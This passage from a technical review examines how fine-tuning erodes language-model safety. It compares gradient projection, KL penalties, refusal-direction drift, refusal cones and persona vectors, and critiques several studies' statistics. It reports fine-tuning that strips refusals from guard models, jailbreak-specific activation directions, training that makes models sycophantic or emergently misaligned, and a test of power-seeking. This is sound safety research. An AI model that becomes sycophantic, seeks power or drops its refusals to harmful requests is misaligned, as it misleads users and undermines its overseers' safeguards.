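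Their other test was less of a forecast because it used models already misaligned by training on insecure code. They checked whether the insecure examples had gradients closer to those of the models' harmful answers than matched secure examples did. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model, where 0.5 is chance. This method can help trace existing damage to its source.

### Orthogonal gradients or a penalty on outputs

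If alignment gradients identify the dangerous directions, removing those directions from each training step should protect alignment. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this approach with six others in *Selective Generalization*. They looked at broader misbehaviour than compliance with harmful requests, and gave each method only a small set of alignment examples.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give bad medical advice while trying to keep it from misbehaving on other subjects. The alignment data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A KL penalty on the alignment data and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere. Mixing the alignment data into the training set slightly reduced general alignment. Giving that data more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the task.

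In the other experiment, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the training data proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but became sycophantic, confirming false claims even when it could give the correct answer. The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. Making the task gradients orthogonal to the alignment gradients gave the best result, but the 95% confidence intervals over six seeds were wide. The KL penalty and a penalty on changes in activations also looked promising.

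Two other methods based on subspaces did poorly. O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal, did so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. Safe LoRA, which projects updates using the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's, trailed the other methods in the medical experiment and did poorly on sycophancy. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that this weight difference may represent refusal well but not sycophancy, which chat training may even increase.

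The strong results for the KL penalty fit the curvature theory. For small updates, penalising KL divergence on alignment prompts is almost the same as penalising $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, but it doesn't require estimating *F*. It also penalises the accumulated change in the model's answers, whereas a gradient projection only makes each step harmless to first order. The comparison doesn't prove that curvature explains the results, though, because the KL penalty has an adjustable strength and the projection doesn't.

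The choice of alignment data may matter as much as the method. On questions about greatest common divisors, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy. A Fisher matrix or gradient computed from refusals could similarly miss the loss of other values.

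## Does drift in activations predict safety loss?

Total drift in a model's activations predicts safety loss poorly. Drift along a direction associated with refusal seems to predict it better, but the evidence comes from only a few models.

Researchers can measure drift only once they have a fine-tuned model, and they could test that model's refusals instead. Measuring drift takes less work, though, because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt, with no answers to generate or judge. Developers could therefore track it throughout training.

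### Kinds of drift

Let $h_0(x)$ and $h(x)$ be a layer's activations on prompt $x$ before and after fine-tuning. Overall drift is the average length of $h(x)-h_0(x)$ over prompts. Drift within a safety subspace is the same average, taken after projecting each difference onto the subspace.

The simplest safety subspace is a single refusal direction *r*, usually the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length one. With one direction we can keep the sign:

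$$d(x)=\langle h(x)-h_0(x),\,r\rangle$$

A negative value means that the activations moved away from refusal.

A different approach is to estimate the refusal direction again in the fine-tuned model and take the cosine between the old and new directions.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first of two activation coordinates is above 2. Before fine-tuning, harmless prompts are at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (4, 0), so the refusal direction is (1, 0). Here are four possible effects of fine-tuning:

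| Change | Overall drift, harmful prompts | Signed drift, harmful prompts | Cosine of old and new directions | Distance between groups | Still refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts move by (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| Harmful prompts move by (0, 8) | 8 | 0 | 0.45 | 8.9 | yes |
| Harmful prompts move by (−3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | no |
| All prompts move by (−3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 1 | 4 | no |

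Overall drift is largest in the two cases where the model stays safe, and the cosine is 1 in both cases where it becomes unsafe. Only the signed drift separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones, and this depends on the later layers staying the same, because a model could also stop refusing if its later layers stopped responding to the first coordinate.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that real models can also lose safety without much extra total drift.

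### Guard models that stopped refusing

Guard models are classifiers that screen prompts before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and measured the activations in the last layer:

| | Granite Guardian | WildGuard | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts | 85% → 0% | 35% → 5% | 5% → 15% |
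| CKA with the original model | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Class separation | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| Drift within the safety subspace | 48.6 | 17.2 | 46.0 |

Class separation is the distance between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the sum of the two groups' average spreads. (The paper calls it a Fisher score, but it has nothing to do with Fisher information.)

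Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and class separation predict safety better than the size of the drift does. Their table doesn't clearly show this. WildGuard and LlamaGuard have the same CKA, but one refused less after fine-tuning and the other refused more. In both models, class separation moved in the opposite direction to refusals. The size of the drift was no better a predictor, since it was almost three times as large in LlamaGuard as in WildGuard.

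WildGuard's class separation, the ratio of the distance between the two groups to the spread within them, rose because the spread shrank more than the distance. The distance fell by 28%, from 11.03 to 7.94, while the reported scores imply that the spread fell by about 31%. The smaller distance could matter if the later computation depends on a fixed threshold.

Granite Guardian seems to support the geometric explanation much better, but the model may have broken. Its CKA, its class separation, the distance between its groups and the cosine between its old and new activations are all 0.00. We would see the same values if the last layer produced a vector of zeros for every prompt, perhaps because of a numerical error. All of its answers to the harmful prompts were ambiguous (they neither refused nor complied), and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as off-topic and incoherent. A model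 in that state has lost its capabilities along with its safety, and anyone could detect this without CKA by reading a few answers.

They also report that 77% of Granite Guardian's activation change was inside the safety subspace, and take this as a sign that fine-tuning specifically overwrites safety directions. But the way they build the subspace makes this doubtful. They stack the harmful and harmless activations, each group centered on its own mean, with scaled copies of the difference between the two means, and keep the top 32 singular vectors. Only the scaled copies carry information about what separates harmful from harmless prompts. Most of the other directions describe how prompts differ within each group, perhaps in topic or length. Any large change in activations would probably have a big component in such a subspace. A subspace built the same way from two groups of harmless prompts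 would be a good control.

The refusal rates are rough too, because they come from only 20 prompts. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, and LlamaGuard from one to three. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, which is an odd way to score a classifier, and 90% of LlamaGuard's answers were already ambiguous before fine-tuning. WildGuard probably did become less safe, since attack success on four standard benchmarks also rose, from 9.2% to 17.1%.

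### Does the refusal direction stay in place?

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared refusal directions across a much wider range of models. They used 20 publicly available models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, almost all fine-tuned by third parties. For each one, they measured the cosine similarity between its refusal direction and that of the official chat model from the same family, then compared this similarity with how much worse the model had become.

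The association was weak. Across all 20 models, the Spearman correlation was no larger than about 0.3 in absolute value, and for the 12 smaller models it was −0.23. Han and Takahashi conclude that the cosine should not be used to decide whether a model is fit to deploy.

However, their measure of degradation averages compliance with harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. We have little reason to expect the refusal direction to predict a model's score on a knowledge exam. If we rank the 12 smaller models by their safety scores alone, the correlation with the cosine is about −0.5. For the eight Llama models it is about −0.8, so the models whose refusal direction had turned the most had generally lost the most safety. One of the eight is the original base model, which never had chat training, but the correlation is almost as strong without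 it.

The four small Qwen models show the opposite pattern, with a correlation of +0.8:

| Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned for | Cosine | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 0.71 | +18.5 |
| Acting as a guard model | 0.92 | +0.5 |
| Following instructions, with harmful data | 0.98 | −2.7 |
| Competitive programming | 0.97 | −13.5 |

With four models, a correlation this strong, whether positive or negative, is quite likely to arise by chance. The last row is still a clear counterexample, because that model lost 13.5 points of safety while its refusal direction stayed almost the same. The first row shows that the refusal direction can also turn while a model becomes safer, and a cosine can't distinguish that change from damage.

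Some cosines near 1 are uninformative simply because training could not have changed activations at the layer measured. One 27-billion-parameter model in the panel, which its developer had trained to comply with jailbreaks, has a cosine of 1.00. Its LoRA update changed only layers 48 to 63, but Han and Takahashi measured the refusal direction at layer 28.

The cosine also shifted by about 0.5 for several models when researchers chose a different layer or averaged over more of the prompt's final tokens. Safety scores are noisy too. The panel's scores come from a majority vote of three judge models, and all three agreed on only about 22% of the answers checked. Even a good measure of drift would correlate imperfectly with such scores.

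### What a single direction misses

A refusal direction averages over many prompts, so it can hide features that matter only for some of them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained the model to refuse jailbreaks, which lowered the average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each layer, they fitted a linear map *W* (plus a constant) from the activations before this training to the activations after it, and took the SVD of $W-I$, where *I* is the identity matrix. *W* would equal *I* if training had changed nothing, so the top singular vectors give the main directions of change.

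In later layers, the top direction alone predicted quite accurately whether the model would refuse. Several smaller directions responded to particular kinds of jailbreak. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", another to attempts to give the model a new role, and a third to instructions to begin with a cheerful agreement. Pan and colleagues removed this third direction while the model was answering, which affected its ability to recognise one type of automated attack.

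Pan and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe, a single direction fitted to separate refusals from compliance. In early layers, the probe predicted refusals better than the top direction of change did. The best of the first 100 directions of change came closer to the probe's accuracy, although every one of them was nearly perpendicular to it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the probe combines several safety features. Picking the best of 100 directions inflates accuracy somewhat, but selection probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the best directions taken from the trained model's activations themselves did not predict refusals.

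An average over harmful prompts can hide the loss of a feature that only some of them use. Suppose all harmful prompts have a strength of 10 along one feature, and the tenth of them that use role-play also have a strength of 5 along a second, perpendicular feature. The average difference from harmless prompts is then (10, 0.5). If fine-tuning deletes the second feature, the average difference becomes (10, 0), and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.999. The model could now fail on every role-play jailbreak even though its refusal direction has barely changed.

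### Rotation of a refusal cone

One remedy is to track several directions at once. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a refusal cone, which is the set of all combinations of *k* refusal directions with no negative coefficients. They estimate the directions before and after fine-tuning, and define cone drift as

$$1-\frac1k\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*=1-\frac1k\sum_i\cos\theta_i$$

The columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are orthonormal bases for the old and new directions, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. Cone drift is therefore one minus the average cosine. Because it doesn't square the cosines, it can differ between pairs of planes that have the same MSO. In the earlier example, it is 0.5 for *P* and *Q* and 0.29 for *P* and *R*.

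Asif and Amiri track three other quantities on harmful prompts:

- projected magnitude, the length of the activation's projection onto the original refusal subspace;
- alignment, the cosine between the activation and that projection;
- interference, the share of a training step's effect on the activation, by length, that lies inside the subspace.

Like other subspace measures, these formulas ignore sign, even though a cone has a definite orientation, so they would not detect fine-tuning that reversed the refusal signal.

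As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on ten harmful examples, alignment and projected magnitude fell, while cone drift, interference and attack success rose. Attack success reached about 70% to 75% after LoRA training. This is consistent with cone drift causing the loss of safety, but it is weak evidence that drift predicts that loss, because almost anything that grows during training would correlate with attack success within a single run.

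An intervention by Asif and Amiri provides some further support. They froze the model's weights, trained small modules to edit its activations, and penalised the part of each edit that lay inside the refusal subspace. With this training on the same ten examples, attacks on Llama succeeded at most 2% of the time, but accuracy on school mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% after LoRA.

The safety results have an unexplained inconsistency. On one set of harmful requests, the protected Llama model refused 99% of the time, yet 21% of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. The figures can't both be right unless the judge gave high ratings to refusals.

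### Drift along a named trait

The most direct test of signed drift comes from *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. After fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content, two Qwen2.5 chat models fulfilled more of a set of 300 harmful requests. The share rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

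The paper chose where to measure drift by dividing the CKA distance between the old and new models on harmful prompts by the same distance on harmless ones. In the 3B model, this ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. The paper then averaged each prompt's signed drift across the layers around each model's peak and compared it with the change in how harmful the answer was. The Spearman correlations were 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. Both are statistically significant, but they leave most of the variation between prompts unexplained.

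Drift away from refusal is negative, so if it makes answers more harmful, drift should correlate negatively with the increase in harmfulness. The paper reports positive correlations but describes them as showing that drift away from refusal goes with greater harm. The calculation presumably subtracts the new harmfulness score from the old one or reverses the sign of the drift.

Average drift was less useful for comparing the two models. It was −7.08 for the 7B model but only −0.013 for the 3B model, although harmful compliance roughly doubled in both. In the 3B model, some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it, so the average was close to zero. Reporting drift for each layer would keep these opposite shifts from cancelling out.

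The paper then added a penalty on the squared drift to the training objective. For the 7B model, penalising five layers lowered harmful compliance to 11.3%, slightly below its starting level. For the 3B model, penalising seven layers nearly eliminated drift in those layers, but safety did not recover because the later layers drifted as much as before. Anyone monitoring only those seven layers would have concluded that the model was safe. Penalising 14 layers brought harmful compliance back to 10.0%.

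These experiments are good evidence that drift along the refusal direction contributes to safety loss in these two models. But part of the 7B result may instead have come from the penalty making that model use long reasoning less often, since its harmful answers were concentrated in its long reasoning.

The correlations also come from models chosen because they had become less safe while keeping their reasoning ability. The analysis of drift leaves out two runs with a 14B Qwen model, one with Gemma, one with Ministral and one with a different mathematics dataset, because they did not meet this criterion. So it's unclear how often a developer using the measure as a warning would get false alarms.

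Persona vectors extend the same idea to traits other than refusal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers start from a plain-language description of a trait, collect related activations, and take the difference in means between two contrasting groups. They can then add the vector to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or use it to monitor the model. Projecting the activation change from fine-tuning onto the vector gives a signed drift for that trait.

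Persona vectors are one of the few tools here that could apply to value training in the broad sense, because a developer could build one for honesty or care as well as for refusal. They would share the weaknesses of any single direction. For example, an honesty vector might capture whether a model tells outright lies but miss whether it leaves out inconvenient facts, so it would be sensible to check each vector against the model's behaviour before relying on it.

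### Similarity between the two datasets

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose measuring the similarity between the data used for safety training and the data used afterwards. They argue that safety is less durable when the two are alike. Unlike drift, this measure can help a developer choose between datasets before training on them.

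To test this, they trained Llama-2 base models to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The refusal data came from 7,774 harmful prompts, each with the response of the official Llama-2 chat model. They ran this data and the later training data through a chat model without safety training, and took the cosine between the activations at the last token. They then selected the 1,000 or 5,000 refusal examples that were most similar to the later data, the same number of the least similar, or a random sample. These are the percentages of harmful answers after later training on harmless data:

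| Model and refusal examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, 5,000 | Dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, 1,000 | Dialogue summaries | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | Dialogue summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
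| 13B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, 1,000 | Dialogue summaries | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar refusal data gave the safest model in every row, and in seven of eight comparisons with harmful later data. The exception was the 7B model trained on 5,000 refusal examples and then on 100 openly harmful ones, where the least similar data gave the least safe model. Most of the gaps are small. With 300 test prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about four points, so the consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence than any single row.

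Two results cast doubt on whether similarity itself is responsible. If it were, random data should fall between the most and least similar data, but it was the worst in three of the four Alpaca rows. The 13B models also differed before any later training. With 5,000 refusal examples, the models given the most similar data already produced harmful answers 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those given the least similar. That gap of about six points is more than half of the largest gap in the table. Perhaps the refusal examples least like everyday instructions are the most blatantly harmful, and so the most like the test prompts. The 7B models are the fairer test because they started almost equal, and their gaps ranged from 3 to 7 points.

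Other choices affected safety more. Using all 7,774 refusal examples gave a safer model than any of the subsets in the table, for both model sizes and both harmless datasets. Mixing safety examples into the later training helped even more. When they made up 3% of the Alpaca data, the share of harmful answers from the 7B model trained on the 5,000 least similar refusal examples fell from 39.7% to 17.3%.

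## How should a measure be chosen and checked?

No similarity score suits every question. Klabunde and colleagues point out that representational similarity has no general ground truth, because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, the features they rely on and much else. It therefore makes sense to start from the practical question and pick the measure that comes closest to answering it:

| Question | What to compare | Measure | Baseline | What it can't show |
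|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this value training cost mathematics? | Gradients on the value data and on mathematics problems | Signed inner product, recomputed during training | Inner products with gradients on ordinary chat data | The size of the loss, or damage from curvature |
| Has value training changed how the model does mathematics? | Outputs on mathematics problems | KL divergence from the original model | Models trained for as long on neutral data | Whether the answers got worse |
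| Has later training weakened refusal? | Activations on harmful prompts, before and after | Signed drift along the refusal direction, layer by layer | Reruns with other seeds; drift along other directions of similar variance | Failures on particular jailbreaks; changes in later layers |
| Which of several runs did least damage? | Activations on the same prompts | Debiased CKA with the original model | Learning rate and update length | Which capability suffered, or how much |
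| Do two kinds of training share directions? | Weight updates | MSO on both sides | Random subspaces, unrelated fine-tuning, reruns | Whether the overlap helps or harms |

CKA had the highest correlation for ranking runs in Xia's CLIP study, though it was not clearly better than simpler measures. For refusal, signed drift seems a better choice than the cosine between the old and new refusal directions, which was only weakly associated with damage across Han and Takahashi's 20 models.

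### When to test the model directly

If the model is already trained and a good test exists, running the test is nearly always less work and more informative than computing a similarity score. Researchers need test results anyway to interpret the score.

For example, GSM8K, a common test of school mathematics, has 1,319 problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model can answer them fairly quickly on one GPU. Suppose the model gets about 80% right both before and after value training. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing the two versions of the model question by question. If they differ in whether they answer correctly on 10% of the problems, the question-by-question comparison lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points.

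The smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Pairing the questions therefore lowers the smallest detectable loss from 4.4 points to 2.4. These figures assume that the questions are independent. If a test samples several answers to each question, the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one (*evalci*, 2026).

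A direct safety test also takes fairly little compute. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave each model 440 harmful requests and used another 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. Much smaller tests may be too imprecise. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

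Similarity scores are more useful before training, when there is no trained model to test, and for frequent checks during training. They may also help with rare behaviour, which takes many replies to measure directly. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

Direct tests can also miss a change if they use only one setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take more resources or autonomy than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. The change also appeared in the model's activations, where a reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value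 in a model trained only on harmful advice. But Kaplan took these readings with reasoning off, so repeating the direct test in that mode would have been enough to detect the change.

### A procedure for character training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and two other chat models to adopt various personas. One of them, "flourishing", tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character, and the student learns through DPO to prefer those answers to its own. The student then trains on 12,000 transcripts in which it describes itself or talks to itself in character. Both stages use LoRA at rank 64. (The paper gives the learning rate as 5⁻⁵, which presumably means 5 × 10⁻⁵.)

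Maiya and colleagues conclude that this training reduces capabilities only with a deliberately malicious persona, but their results leave some doubt. With the flourishing persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9, or about four standard errors. Another of its scores rose by more than ten points. Llama's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 67.4 to 64.1. The paper gives a standard error of over 3 points for that exam, but the exam has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error should be nearer 0.4 and the drop may well be real.

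They did not test mathematics. To find out whether subspace overlap predicts a loss there, a researcher could do the following:

1. Before training anything, choose the prompts, the layers, the measure and the mathematics test.
2. Train two personas at five LoRA ranks from 8 to 128 and at two learning rates, with three seeds each. This makes 60 runs of 20 configurations. Use the same number of singular vectors in every comparison, and no more than the lowest LoRA rank.
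3. Train control models on the same prompts, but with the teacher answering normally instead of in character.
4. Make random updates by keeping the singular values of a trained update and replacing its singular vectors with random ones.
5. For every run, record the update length and learning rate as well as the overlap and the mathematics score.

Choosing the layers in advance matters because searching over them can easily produce a false result. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. If they were independent and none were truly related to capability loss, at least one would still pass the 5% significance level 76% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that the chance level of ordinary CKA also differs between layers, which distorts comparisons between them. Debiased CKA avoids this.

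Changing the rank of an update can also change its strength, so an apparent effect of rank in a rank sweep could be an effect of strength. In the rank sweep on Mistral in *The Intruder Threshold*, the strength of the update's strongest direction ranged from 0.72 to 1.14 times the typical strength needed to create an intruder.

Reruns with other seeds show how much a measure varies when nothing important has changed. For some traits, Kaplan's activation readings differed between two seeds by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the test prompts changed them by only 1% to 3%. Error bars based on prompts alone would have been much too narrow. The outcome also varies between seeds. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests after training with one seed and 82% with another, although random variation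 in its answers may account for some of the gap.

The control models separate the effect of the character from the effect of fine-tuning in general. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading without making the model behave worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the extra shift from harmful content. In character training, the preferred answers all come from GLM and the rejected ones from the student, Qwen, so part of the update may just teach Qwen to write like GLM. A control whose preferred answers are GLM's normal ones keeps that part of the update and removes the persona.

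The random updates test whether size alone explains the damage. They should match the character-training update's singular values as well as its overall length, because concentrated updates create intruder dimensions more easily than spread-out ones. If random updates reduce mathematics performance as much as character training does, there is little reason to attribute the damage to shared directions.

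### How many runs are enough?

The 60 runs provide at most 20 independent data points. The three seeds of each configuration use the same data, rank and learning rate, so they will usually have similar overlap and losses. Treating them as independent would count much the same evidence three times. It is better to average overlap and loss across each configuration's seeds, then correlate the 20 pairs of averages.

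These are the Spearman correlations needed to pass the 5% level in a two-sided test, from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*:

| Independent configurations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 0.29 |

We can check the first row by counting. Six runs have 720 possible orderings, and 24 of them (3.3%) give a correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction. The next lower possible value is 0.829, which 42 orderings (5.8%) reach or exceed, and that is above the 5% threshold.

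For the character-training runs, the correlation would have to be at least 0.45, and possibly higher, because the 20 configurations share two personas and two learning rates and so are not independent. Computing the correlation separately at each learning rate is also useful because it rules out learning rate as the explanation, but with only ten configurations at each rate, the correlation would have to reach 0.65.

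### When pooling reverses the result

Here is an invented dataset with four LoRA configurations and four that use full fine-tuning:

| Method (invented data) | Overlap with mathematics | Points lost in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Within each method, more overlap always goes with more loss, so the Spearman correlation is 1. When we pool the eight configurations, the full fine-tuning runs take the four lowest ranks for overlap and the four highest for loss. Every configuration's two ranks then differ by *d* = 4, and the correlation is

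$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times128}{8\times63}\approx-0.52$$

This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It could arise here if full fine-tuning makes much longer updates, which do more damage despite overlapping less.

Either correlation on its own can lead to a bad decision. The positive one might lead someone to choose full fine-tuning for its low overlap and lose at least seven points, while the negative one might lead them to pick the LoRA run with the most overlap, which is the worst of the four. Researchers should report both correlations and use the overlap only to compare runs that share a method.

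In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) studied about 150 image models. One of their measures describes how quickly the large singular values of a model's weight matrices tail off. Among models of the same depth, better models tended to have lower values, but this trend reversed for one of the contest's two tasks when they pooled models of different depths.

Averaging correlations across groups can also mislead if it ignores their signs. In Xia's study, the within-group correlations between the change in attention entropy and retained accuracy averaged 0.86 in absolute value, but only 0.39 with the sign fixed in advance. The fixed-sign average for CKA was 0.79.

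### Predicting new configurations

Researchers should next test whether the measure can predict the results of runs that played no part in choosing it. They should choose the measure, its sign and any fitted formula using one set of configurations, then apply them unchanged to another. Holding out only some of the seeds is not enough, because the held-out runs would be nearly identical to runs used for fitting. In the character-training study, the held-out runs could use different personas, since Maiya and colleagues released training data for 11 personas.

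The comparison should include learning rate and update length, which might also predict the drop in mathematics performance. One formula could predict the drop from these two alone, and a second could add the overlap. The overlap is worth measuring only if the second formula makes smaller errors on the new personas.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar set a pass mark before scanning any models: their formula had to come within a factor of two of the true threshold for at least 70% of layers. It passed, and combining two versions of the formula later raised the share from 82% to 98%. They chose the combination after seeing the results, so some of the improvement could have been luck. They therefore tested it on six adapters that other people had trained, and it came within a factor of two for 99.7% of layers.

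### Removing the suspect component

A measure can predict damage well on new runs even if overlap doesn't cause the damage. A more direct test of causation is to remove the part of the update that lies along the suspect directions and see whether mathematics performance recovers. Let $\Delta$ be the update to a weight matrix, and let $P$ be the projection onto the main directions of the layer's inputs on mathematics problems. The suspect component is $\Delta P$, and removing it leaves $\Delta(I-P)$.

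The control removes a random component of the same length, and its directions need to be chosen carefully. Suppose $P$ covers eight of the 3,584 input directions in one of Qwen's layers, and $\Delta P$ has 30% of the update's length. Eight random directions would typically contain only about 5% of the length. Subtracting 30% along them would mean subtracting about six times what is there, which would reverse the update along those directions and make it about five times as large there. A better control chooses its random directions from among those the update uses. For a rank-64 update, removing about six of them would take out a component with 9% of the update's squared length, and so 30% of its length.

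Rescaling is less of a problem when a method keeps a component instead of removing it. *PreSO* (2026) trains a model using corrections to its activations and compares keeping the main directions of each correction with keeping random ones. Even with the random corrections rescaled to the same length, keeping the main directions gave better results on two mathematics competitions, so length alone did not explain the advantage.

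*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a much larger effect. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a "persona" subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5%. The experiment used only one random subspace, which may also have contained much less of the model's normal activity. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have blocked the training as a whole.

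The same could happen with character training. If removing the suspect component restores mathematical ability but also erases the persona, it has only undone the training. Researchers should therefore measure both, perhaps using a classifier for the persona like the one Maiya and colleagues trained to recognise personas from a model's answers. They should also repeat the random removal. If the suspect directions were no different from random ones, removing them would restore more mathematical ability than every one of 19 random removals only one time in 20.
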